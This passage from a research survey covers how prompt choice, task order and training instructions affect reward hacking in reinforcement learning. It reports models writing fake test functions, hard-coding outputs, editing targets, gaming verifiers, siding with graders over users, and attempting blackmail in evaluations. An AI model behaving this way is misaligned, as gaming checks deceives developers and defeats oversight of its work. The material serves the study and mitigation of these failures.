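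Pre-PPO would tend to keep the original needle question if its answers scored badly, since it doesn't check whether a low-scoring prompt makes sense. The two approaches suit different conditions. Machine-written prompts are often badly formed, and a low score helps identify the bad ones. In ByteDance's first run, 90% of the scores were suspiciously high, so a low score was a sign that the reward model was not yet overrating the answers.

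A low score can also result from a problem with the reference. If the listed solution to a mathematics problem is wrong, a correct answer gets a low score, so selecting low-scoring prompts concentrates these errors. If 2% of all prompts have wrong solutions and they all fall in the lowest-scoring tenth, selecting that tenth gives a set in which 20% of prompts have wrong solutions. On creative prompts, the reference may be an unusually lucky sample, or the reward model that picked it may have overrated it for the same superficial features that the policy later exploits, so that a good, plain answer unfairly loses to it.

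For mathematics, developers can find listed solutions that may be wrong by comparing them with the model's own answers. *Magistral* (2025) reports that Mistral removed problems when most of the model's answers agreed with each other but not with the listed solution. ByteDance used a similar test for Seed1.5-Thinking and had human experts check the suspicious cases. The test works less well for stories, because good stories written for the same prompt can differ.

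*Seed1.5-Thinking* also describes a modified form of Pre-PPO for prompts without a known answer. ByteDance's engineers removed prompts whose reward had risen by more than a set amount in an earlier training run. They also removed prompts whose answers all received similar scores. This second rule would remove some of the prompts with an unbeatable reference, since every answer to them scores near zero. Unlike Shen and colleagues, they justify the first rule by saying that prompts with a large rise may be too simple or too common in the data, and that training hard on them reduces the variety of the model's answers too early.

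### Ending with the reward model

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind the code-first schedule to a whole training process. Amazon's researchers started with a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. They trained it on reasoning, then coding, then instruction following and three kinds of agent tasks, and finally prompts scored by a reward model. The one exception to ordering by type of reward was instruction following, which ran early even though a language model judged some of the answers. The researchers allowed this because the model being trained already came close to meeting the judge's criteria and could gain little reward by exploiting the judge's errors. They did not compare this order with the reverse, so the result does not show how much the order contributed.

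For the last stage, Chang and colleagues tried prompts from several public collections and found that a low reward can also come from a mismatch between the prompts and the reward model. Of the three collections they compared, HelpSteer3, a varied set of fairly complex requests, was the one where the reward model separated preferred from rejected existing answers by the widest margin. Yet when they trained on its prompts, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They attribute this to the reward model's unreliable scores on new answers from the model being trained. Under Pre-PPO, a slow rise in reward would have counted in favor of these prompts.

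They chose HH-RLHF instead, an older collection of mostly short conversations, and kept 75,815 of its prompts. Training on this collection had noticeably damaged the model's coding and instruction following before they filtered out examples with empty or broken answers. After training on the filtered prompts, the model's win rate on creative writing in Arena-Hard rose from 38.6% to 53.0%, and the other abilities they monitored during the stage changed by no more than 1.3 points.

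A stalled score can thus call for opposite remedies. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model, usually traced such plateaus to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were practically impossible, or flaws in the data or verifier that made a shortcut easier than reasoning. Harder prompts would help with the first problem but make the second worse. The third requires fixing the reward or removing the prompts on which it fails. Developers cannot identify the cause from the score alone.

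## The order of coding tasks and the start of reward hacking

ByteDance's researchers began with coding prompts because they considered unit tests the hardest reward to exploit. But a model that can replace the tests can earn the reward without solving the problem, and the order of the prompts affects how soon it learns to do this. Researchers at Google studied this effect in *SimHack* with programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing job interview questions. They trained small models 325 times on tasks with a planted loophole, then built a simulator that uses a few low-compute runs to predict when hacking will become dominant in a larger run.

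### The planted loophole

In 305 of the runs, the prompts came from a set of 992 medium and hard problems. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests would evaluate the answer but didn't show its code. A model could therefore write its own run_tests that checked nothing. Code received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the model's own version, so a successful hack received the same reward as a correct solution.

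The researchers labeled every answer as correct, hacking or other. They counted an answer as hacking if it included a harmful test function, for example one that accepted a program that always returns 0. They did so even if the hack failed or the code also solved the problem, so they dated the start of hacking earlier than they would have by counting only successful hacks.

The other 20 runs used a loophole that rewarded memorization. The prompt asked for the "most minimalist" code and showed a few example tests, and passing those examples was enough for the full reward, so a model could just list the expected outputs. In these runs, an answer counted as hacking only if it passed every example and failed every other test.

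The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B (205 runs) and Qwen3-4B (120 runs) with GRPO and without written reasoning. A typical step used 16 problems with 16 rollouts each. The runs differed in problem order, number of rollouts, learning rate and other settings, and the researchers call each combination of these a recipe.

The onset of hacking here means the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. A model's hacking rate before training predicts its onset poorly, since some models with a higher starting rate took much longer to reach half. Repeated runs of the same recipe also gave different onsets, so the simulator predicts a range.

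### Predicting the onset

The simulator contains no language model. For each problem, it stores only three probabilities: that an answer is correct, that it hacks, and that it does neither. A simulated training step works as follows:

1. Take the problems that the chosen order assigns to this step.
2. For each problem, draw the planned number of rollouts at random from its three probabilities.
3. Give each rollout an advantage, as GRPO does.
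4. Adjust the probabilities of every problem, including those outside the batch.

The last step represents the effect of shared weights. Let Δ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of hacking on one problem, compared with an answer labeled "other". Without a smoothing term that the researchers add, the update is

Δ′ = Δ + η(AΔ + b)

where η grows with the learning rate. The numbers A and b depend on the rollouts in the batch. A positive b raises the tendency to hack on this problem, and A strengthens or weakens the change that has already built up. Correct answers have their own version of the equation. To calculate A and b, the simulator learns one short list of numbers for how strongly each problem affects others and another for how strongly others affect it. This avoids learning a separate effect for each of nearly a million pairs of problems.

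The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all using the same random order. They then predicted the onset of reward hacking for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the recipes. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67.

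The recipe with a lower learning rate makes these errors look slightly smaller, because both methods had an error of exactly zero on it. This is probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts, in which case the researchers record the last step as the onset. Without this recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. Its estimates of unusually early onsets were also only slightly better than those from five real runs.

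The ten small runs took about 133 GPU hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. But the simulator also requires the starting probabilities, which the researchers estimated from 1,024 answers to each problem. That is about a million answers, as many as the larger model generates in roughly 20 average training runs. They have to estimate these probabilities only once for each starting model, so the method is useful mainly to a developer who wants to compare many recipes.

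### Eight orders of the same problems

The researchers tested four ordinary orders: random, easiest problems first, most frequently hacked problems first, and most frequently hacked problems last. They also designed orders by hand to delay hacking and used the four that did best in the simulator in real training runs. With these four hand-designed orders, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with the ordinary orders.

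Clean accuracy, the share of answers that were correct without hacking, was 4.7% higher in relative terms (for example, 31.4% instead of 30%). The researchers measured it just before hacking took over, so some of the gain may come from the longer training before that point.

The results show that task order can have a large effect on when reward hacking starts. They are weaker evidence that the simulator selects orders well, because all the hand-made designs were meant to delay hacking and the researchers report no real runs of the designs they rejected. The rank correlation of 0.79 between simulated and real onsets across the eight orders is better evidence that the simulator can distinguish between orders. *SimHack* does not describe the four winning orders, so other developers can't copy them.

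Training on the easiest problems first, a common choice in reinforcement learning, led to reward hacking earlier than many of the alternative orders did. The researchers conjecture that this happens because the difficult problems come later and fill whole batches. The model rarely solves them correctly, so there are few honest successes to compete with a hack once it finds one.

They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for why practice on the easy problems didn't help more, since that practice should have made correct answers to the hard ones more common. Training on the hardest problems first would be a useful comparison, because batches would also fill with hard problems, but the model would not yet have practiced on easy ones.

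### How hacks compete with honest solutions

A simple calculation shows why difficulty could matter. Suppose a model hacks in 2% of its rollouts on each of two tasks, and every hack earns the full reward. It solves one task honestly in 30% of rollouts and the other in 1%, so the pass rates p are 0.32 and 0.03. In a large group, GRPO gives each rewarded rollout, honest or not, an advantage of √((1 − p)/p).

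| | Solved honestly 30% of the time | Solved honestly 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks as a share of rewarded rollouts | 6% | 67% |
| Advantage of each hack, very large group | 1.46 | 5.69 |
| Average advantage of each hack, group of 16 | 1.40 | 3.38 |

A hack on the harder task gets about 3.9 times the advantage of a hack on the easier task in a very large group, and 2.4 times in a group of 16. Honest solutions receive 15 times as much total reinforcement as hacks on the easier task, but only half as much on the harder one. If every honest attempt at a task succeeds, a hack earns the same reward as every other answer in the group and has no advantage.

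The calculation assumes that the hacking rate is the same on both tasks, which may not be true. It also covers only the reinforcement on each task, not the effects tasks have on one another.

*SimHack* also reports that hacking started earlier with more rollouts per prompt. If the model hacks in 0.1% of its answers, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one hack, compared with 6.2% for a group of 64. But the paper measures onset in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many answers as a step with 16, so an earlier onset doesn't necessarily mean that the model needed fewer answers to learn the hack.

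### Training on easier problems

The effect of difficulty is easier to see when the order is random and only the set of problems changes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B with the same run_tests loophole on a hard set and an easy set of 992 problems each. Before training, the model succeeded in 20% of attempts on the hard set and 49% on the easy set.

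Hacking took over in all ten runs on the hard set but in only 60% of those on the easy set, where it started about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues extended the easy-set runs from 400 steps to 800 to check whether the easy set had only delayed hacking, but the hacking rates barely changed.

Their hard set came from a common kind of filter. They removed the problems that the model had solved in all 16 attempts, which lowered the average pass rate from about 38% to 20%. Developers often remove such problems to avoid silent groups. A problem the model always solves does not reinforce honest work, but it doesn't reinforce a hack either, and it takes a place in the batch that a harder problem would otherwise fill. A filter that makes training more efficient can therefore also make hacking more likely. (Pre-PPO seems to point the other way, since it favors low-scoring prompts, but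 there a low score suggested that the reward model was not yet overrating the answers.)

Easier prompts don't help with every kind of hack. Wong and colleagues also trained the model to write short biographies, rewarding it for both detail and accuracy, and it learned to invent facts. In one version where a monitor screened out suspicious answers, easier biographies made the hacking slightly worse.

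### Harder tasks after training

Models can also take more shortcuts on harder tasks after training. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave 14 models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels which trains go east, and the model must find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A verifier that checks only the trains in the puzzle also accepts an answer that just lists the eastbound ones.

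Helff and colleagues caught this shortcut by renaming the trains and checking each answer again. A list of the old names fails this second check, while a real rule still passes. They found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier puzzle levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. The table gives the counts for the models that used the shortcut, with 250 puzzles in each column.

| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 |
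|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts, but even when it is excluded, the number of shortcuts rises with difficulty, from 4 in the easier levels to 128 in the harder ones. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at low effort, so more reasoning gave it more chances to find them.

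These counts come from finished models and don't show how the models learned the shortcut. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on the puzzles, one rewarded by the flawed verifier and the other by the verifier that renames the trains. With the flawed verifier, the model began to use shortcuts around step 250. By step 500, its reward was about 3.5 points higher, on a scale of 10, than its answers would have earned after renaming. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Because both copies trained on the same puzzles, the difference here came from the verifier.

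*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports the link between difficulty and reward hacking, using tasks that require tools. Each task has a standard and a hard version with the same possible exploits. The hard version has more data, tighter time limits and additional checks, which raise the median number of tool calls in an honest solution from 12 to 23. Models that almost never hacked the standard versions hacked the hard ones at measurable rates.

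### When easy tasks encourage hacking

Easy tasks can also speed up hacking if the hack pays on top of the reward for honest work. In the experiments described in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write short texts that met up to nine conditions, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. The reward also included a hidden bonus for the word "silver", which the prompts never mentioned:

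reward = (1 − w) × score on the conditions + w × bonus

Here w is the weight of the bonus. Prime Intellect varied the difficulty by changing how many conditions counted and how they combined into a score. It then recorded when half of the answers contained the hidden word.

| What the visible score required | Visible score during training | Steps until half contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every condition | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
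| Meet only the easiest condition | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meet any one condition | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all conditions | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven conditions | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the model could not improve its visible score, either because the task was practically impossible or because the score was already perfect. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the two parts of the reward. If every rollout in a group has the same visible score, only the hidden word can make their rewards differ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a small bonus would then produce full-sized advantages.

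This is compatible with the finding that easier coding problems reduce hacking. Replacing the tests earns no more than solving the problem, so the hack offers no advantage when the problem is easy. The word "silver", however, earns a bonus even in a perfect answer, so easier problems would not remove the incentive to use it. Before choosing easier prompts to reduce hacking, a developer therefore has to know whether the hack replaces honest work or adds to its reward.

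Prime Intellect also added a rule against the letter "v", which made "silver" a violation. Unexpectedly, the model learned to use the word sooner with this rule in place. The rule also made the honest task harder, because many ordinary words contain a "v".

In another set of runs, Prime Intellect asked for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different hidden word each time. "Forgotten", which was in 7.8% of stories before training, reached half of them in 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps, while "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was still just short of half after 100. The company concludes that no hack is rare enough to ignore safely. These results support that only for behavior that appears during sampling. The film quotation in the opening section, which never appeared in 10,000 samples, stayed at zero. The company reports no repeated runs for any of these figures,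 so differences of a few steps mean little.

### Prompts that spread hacking

Some training prompts may do more than others to spread hacking. In the runs with visible example tests, the *SimHack* researchers ranked the problems by their learned effect on hacking elsewhere, and they show one answer to each of the top three:

- For a problem about coloring a grid, the program stored the outputs for three grid sizes and returned 0 for every other size.
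- For a problem about the fewest steps needed to produce n characters, it returned 0 if n was 1 and otherwise returned n.
- For a problem about joining and reversing strings, it reversed everything in a fixed way without searching for the best arrangement.

At first, the model hard-coded outputs less often than it wrote ordinary incorrect programs that happened to pass the examples, but hard-coded outputs later came to dominate training. A developer who inspects only the most frequent failures could therefore miss the prompts that matter most. The researchers report no training runs without these three problems, so the ranking is still a prediction.

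A hack should spread more easily if it works on many prompts. Li and colleagues also ran the multiplication experiment from the opening section with GRPO in groups of eight. Wrong answers that only one prompt accepted again became rarer, but when all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose by 66 percentage points. The wrong answer went from declining to spreading when about 27% of the prompts accepted it. According to their analysis, whether it spreads depends on how much of the model's tendency to give it occurs on prompts that accept it.

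Their results also suggest fixing flaws shared across prompts first. They trained a model on a verifier that accepted two wrong answers per prompt, one shared by all prompts and one specific to each. They then compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. When they removed the shared answer, the model's true accuracy after training was 98.7%, compared with 90.9% when they removed the specific ones. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 percentage points. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so it would not have revealed the problem.

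The run_tests loophole resembles the shared wrong answer because the same trick works on every problem and no prompt penalizes it. Adding problems where the trick fails might therefore slow its spread. Neither group tested this on a language model.

### Training sets built to be exploited

Some researchers fill an entire training set with exploitable tasks to study hacking, but this doesn't always produce a model that hacks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, some as simple as adding a certain comment to the code. The prompts contained disguised hints about the exploits. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters still learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

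EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily extend hacking from one problem to another. It fine-tuned four models on examples of 13 of 26 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Without being told to hack, GPT-OSS 20B used the new exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen3 32B in fewer than 5%. When the prompt asked for exploits, each succeeded about 35% of the time.

The model family can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B learned the run_tests loophole in every run on the hard set. The variety of exploits may also matter. If each of 26 exploits worked on an equal share of the problems, it would succeed on about 4% of them and earn nothing on the rest. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, wrong answers with such limited acceptance declined during training. EleutherAI did not compare its set with one that contained a single exploit, so this remains a possible explanation.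 (Changing the instructions in the prompt can also alter what a model learns from exploitable tasks, as the next section describes.)

When such training does succeed, it can teach a model more than specific tricks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows what it believes its grader rewards. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents that said graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that said the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used the style shows how much the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

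This difference averaged 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and was 86 points for a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. Redwood's version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, changed much less, and Redwood judged that it had learned to hack less thoroughly. These comparisons concern coding style, so they don't show whether either model became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

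Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward than it did for the early version.

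## Instructions added to the training prompts

A developer can keep the tasks and their order the same and change only the instruction that comes with them. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the same set of about 30,000 mathematics problems. They instructed each copy to do something different before answering: reason, plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge, or use relevant examples, although the prompt contained none. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half was for the format, which required the model to put its plan, code or other preparation between matching tags.

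The averages below cover five tests in mathematics, science and code. The last two columns show the model's scores, after training, on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks. With no instruction and no training, the model averaged 40.6%.

| Instruction | Average, instruction only | Average after training | GPQA | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
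| Reason | 39.3% | 47.0% | 28.3% | 70.1% |
| Plan | 37.9% | 45.6% | 24.8% | 68.9% |
| Write code | 37.5% | 46.6% | 25.3% | 78.0% |
| Recall knowledge | 40.2% | 44.0% | 21.7% | 73.2% |
| Use examples | 26.1% | 47.6% | 30.8% | 72.6% |

Training raised the average score with every instruction, but the averages after training are too close to rank. "Use examples" leads "reason" by less than the value of one of the 30 AIME problems. The differences on single tests are larger. On GPQA, for example, the best model answered 18 more questions correctly than the worst.

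The models also learned different habits from the instructions. The model trained to plan wrote more plans than the others, and the one trained to recall knowledge cited more definitions and formulas. But the model trained to use examples rarely gave any. It reasoned much like the first model, but its answers were about a quarter shorter. The model trained to write code often solved the problem in words and then filled the code tags with a comment that no code was necessary, and this still earned the format reward.

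The same kind of instruction seriously harmed a smaller model. Qwen2.5-3B solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training and none of it after training with the planning instruction. It had learned only to produce the right format. Once every rollout in a group earns the format half of the reward and none earns the other half, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO has no signal with which to correct the problem.

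### An arithmetic puzzle with an editable test

An instruction can also affect whether a model learns to hack its reward. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment to measure this precisely. The model receives two short Python files. One lists some numbers and a target, with a blank for an arithmetic expression that must use each number once and equal the target. The other contains a test function that checks the expression. The model returns both files and earns the reward if the returned test passes.

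The model can therefore solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the puzzle. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one model failed to find a solution and changed the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. A separate program, which did not affect the training reward, checked each expression against the original puzzle. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the test the model returned but failed this check.

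Only two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning discovered the hack by themselves. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to a hacking rate of 96%. When they removed the hacks from the o4-mini solutions first, the rate stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without hacking.

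### Permitting the hack and forbidding it

Khalifa and colleagues tried to prevent the hacking with an inoculation prompt, an instruction used only during training that requests or permits an unwanted behavior. They told the model that it could override the checking function to make the test pass. With this instruction in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time. When they removed it for testing, hacking almost disappeared.

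With this method, the share of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved honestly fell early in training and recovered only partly. A likely reason is that a group in which every rollout hacks successfully provides no training signal, so the model learns no arithmetic from it.

Forbidding the hack worked worse. Khalifa and colleagues tried a mild instruction not to modify the test and a stricter one warning that any trick would invalidate the solution. Both kept hacking below 20%, but the model solved only about 40% of the puzzles with the mild instruction and ended up solving none with the strict one. It is unclear why the model collapsed, but a low hacking rate is little evidence of success when the model has stopped solving the task.

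Penalizing detected hacks also kept hacking below 20%, and honest solutions increased throughout training. The penalty requires a way to detect hacks. In Countdown-Code, comparing the returned files with the originals is enough, because every hack changes something other than the blank.

### Hacking on other coding problems

The hacking carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues presented tasks from HumanEval and LeetCode in the same two-file form, with up to three visible tests and the rest hidden, and had another model judge which solutions were hacks. On HumanEval, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages of training. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 4% to 41%. On the harder LeetCode problems, the rates after training were 10% to 14%.

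On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always hacked by rewriting the check, while on HumanEval the models wrote solutions to fit the visible tests. For example, one problem was to find the largest number below n that divides n evenly. Both visible tests had the answer 1, and the model wrote a program that returned 1 for every n.

These rates count only solutions that pass the visible tests, so they can also rise because a model solves fewer problems honestly. For example, five hacks are 5% of 100 passing solutions but 25% of 20. Khalifa and colleagues measured this transfer only in models trained without inoculation, so their results don't show whether an inoculated model would also stop hacking on other kinds of problems.

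### Why the instruction may absorb the behavior

The proposed explanation for inoculation is that the model ties the behavior to the instruction instead of the task. Each update makes the model more likely to hack when given the puzzle with the instruction. Some of this change also affects how the model responds to the puzzle without the instruction, because it uses the same weights in both cases. But if the instruction already makes the model hack, training changes the weights little, so it has less effect on behavior without the instruction.

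The Countdown-Code result fits this account. After supervised fine-tuning, the models hacked almost none of the puzzles. If the instruction quickly brought hacking close to 100%, most groups then provided no training signal and the updates nearly stopped. In that case, the low hacking rate without the instruction may mean that training barely changed how the models answer an ordinary prompt.

How far a behavior spreads also depends on how unusual the training instruction is. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach two small models four behaviors, including reward hacking, under 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. Behaviors tended to spread less to other prompts when this distance was larger (a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and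 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). When Qwen3-4B learned to hack under "You are a helpful assistant", it hacked about as often under other prompts (69.5%) as under that one (69.0%).

### Sampling under one instruction and training under another

An inoculation prompt makes the model misbehave more during training. A related method, recontextualization, avoids this by changing the instruction between sampling and updating. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*:

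1. Sample answers with an instruction that discourages the unwanted behavior, such as "be honest to the user", or with no instruction.
2. Score the answers as usual.
3. Replace the instruction with a more permissive one, such as "lie to the user", and update the model as if it had answered that prompt.

When a training prompt asks the model to lie, rewarding an honest answer teaches the model to be honest despite the instruction. If a lie is rewarded by mistake, the update associates lying with a prompt that asked for it.

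Azarbal and colleagues tested recontextualization on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a flawed reward. To train a reward model, they scored truthful answers 1, detected lies −1 and undetected lies 2. Their detector caught 70% of lies, so the average lie scored −0.1, but an undetected lie scored higher than the truth. When they trained with GRPO and corrected the reward for undetected lies, every recontextualized version scored higher than ordinary training. Part of the benefit may have come from GRPO's limit on each update. Swapping the instruction changes an answer's probability before any training happens, which can trigger the limit early and weaken the update. They acknowledge that this interaction helped.

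With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training did slightly better than recontextualization, ending with 4.4% deceptive answers compared with 6.0%. Recontextualization can also teach a model to ignore instructions, since many of its training examples pair a request to lie with an honest answer. In an experiment on flattery, recontextualized models scored about two points lower than the ordinarily trained model on a test of following precise instructions.

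The effect depends on whether the instruction is added or removed between sampling and the update. When Azarbal and colleagues sampled answers with an instruction that encouraged misbehavior and removed that instruction for the update, the model learned to reward hack even though the reward was accurate. A developer who uses hints to get more successful rollouts and then deletes them from the training data could produce this effect by accident.

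In another variant, the instruction stays in the prompt after training but its content changes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5, for accepting it. Each prompt included a label that corresponded to s and described how easily the evaluator was swayed.

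If s averages 1, a model without the label gets the same average reward whether it accepts or rejects wrong answers. With the label, it can learn to reject them when s is below 1. At test time, Harris and colleagues set the label to 0%, a value that never appeared in training. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. But the method failed in three of nine runs, where the model kept its original tendency to agree.

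### Weaker results on another loophole

Inoculation worked less well on the run_tests loophole from the previous section. In a benchmark of interventions on Qwen3-4B, Wong and colleagues found that it gave only modest protection, which varied widely between runs. When the instruction was removed, some inoculated models rarely hacked, while others hacked almost as much as models trained without inoculation. The most protective instruction described the loophole and gave passing the tests as the sole aim. It also reduced coding performance the most.

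Zhao and colleagues tested inoculation again in the same setting. The table gives the share of answers that were hacks, with standard deviations.

| System prompt at test time | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% ± 6.2 | 23.3% ± 17.4 |
| Programmer | 49.8% ± 7.8 | 42.7% ± 10.4 |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% ± 7.2 | 45.1% ± 11.5 |
| Hacking forbidden | 53.6% ± 8.7 | 39.1% ± 14.8 |

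The improvement was largest with no system prompt, but the variation was also largest. In that condition, the inoculated model solved 40.0% of problems, down from 43.3% before training.

No experiment explains why inoculation did so much better in Countdown-Code. The Countdown models had already seen the hack in their supervised data, and their instruction described exactly how to use it, so they may have had little left to learn. By contrast, Qwen3-4B had almost never attempted its hack before reinforcement learning. The Countdown-Code result needs to be repeated with more models, because the runs on the run_tests loophole differ so much.

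Zhao and colleagues had more success with a penalty for drifting from the original model. While training on the coding tasks, they also sampled answers without a system prompt and applied the penalty to those answers. Hacking stayed at or below 0.2% under every test prompt, and accuracy with no system prompt was 45.1%. Unlike inoculation, the penalty kept the model from learning the hack even under the training prompt.

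### Hacking without broader misbehavior

Inoculation can also be used just to keep a model that hacks its tests from misbehaving in other ways, such as deceiving users or sabotaging oversight. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, compared two ways of doing this. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt included hints about how to exploit the tests. In some runs, the prompt also described reward hacking as acceptable. In others, they first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws.

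The models that learned to hack did so in nearly 100% of rollouts by the end of training. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misbehavior, including attempts at blackmail and framing a colleague, into a score where higher is worse. Without intervention, hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With the instruction, they scored close to models that had never learned to hack. With the documents, they scored higher, between 0.37 and 0.55, although they expressed approval of reward hacking and defended it in debate.

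Changing what a model says about hacking was therefore no substitute for the instruction in the training prompt. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed to break an existing association between hacking and bad behavior, and may have strengthened it. Their experiment doesn't show that inoculation stops the hacking. The evidence on whether it reduces broader misbehavior is mixed, and they cite a replication by other researchers that found no measurable benefit.

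### Prompts that bring the behavior back

If a model learns to associate a behavior with an instruction during training, a similar instruction after training can bring the behavior back. Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful advice, with a system prompt describing the model as a malicious assistant. The trained model gave misaligned answers to 1.2% of unrelated questions without a system prompt, compared with 48.1% when the training prompt was restored.

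Blocking the original wording isn't enough to prevent the behavior. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that prompts with a similar form can trigger it even when they have the opposite meaning. Kwon and colleagues found that similarity in the model's internal activity was a better predictor of which prompts would trigger the behavior than similarity in wording (a rank correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.67 for the 7-billion-parameter model). A developer who checks only for similar phrases could therefore miss some triggers.

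Reinforcement learning may reduce this problem, because the model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers reduced triggered failures but did not eliminate them. They did not test reinforcement learning directly.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type, trained it to represent the unwanted behavior, and removed it before deployment. They tested the method on a Qwen model after supervised fine-tuning on reckless sports advice. When the prompt included the English instruction or a close variant, 32% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had been trained with a standard form of inoculation, compared with 0.1% if it had been trained with the new token. The method also reduced triggered reward hacking, but it failed for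 sycophancy and harassment. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk parts of training Claude Opus 4.6, so the trigger problem also matters for deployed models.

### Instructions that change what the model tries

An inoculation prompt can also introduce a hack that the model would not otherwise have found. Six of the eight models that started Countdown-Code without supervised fine-tuning never learned to hack. An instruction explaining the loophole would have shown them how, and any hacking that then leaked to ordinary prompts would have been a new problem. The method makes more sense when a developer expects the model to find the loophole anyway.

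Instructions can also steer the model away from useful attempts (a later section covers instructions to say "I don't know"). Recontextualization with an instruction that discourages hacking produces fewer hacks to learn from, but it still needs rollouts that solve the task. If the instruction has the same effect as the strict warning in Countdown-Code, there are no honest successes to reinforce, whichever prompt the developer pairs with the rollouts afterwards.

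## Adding unanswerable questions

Most prompt sets for RLVR contain only problems with a known answer, so "I don't know" never earns a reward and models tend to say it less often as they train. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this decline and tried to reverse it by replacing some of the training problems with unanswerable ones.

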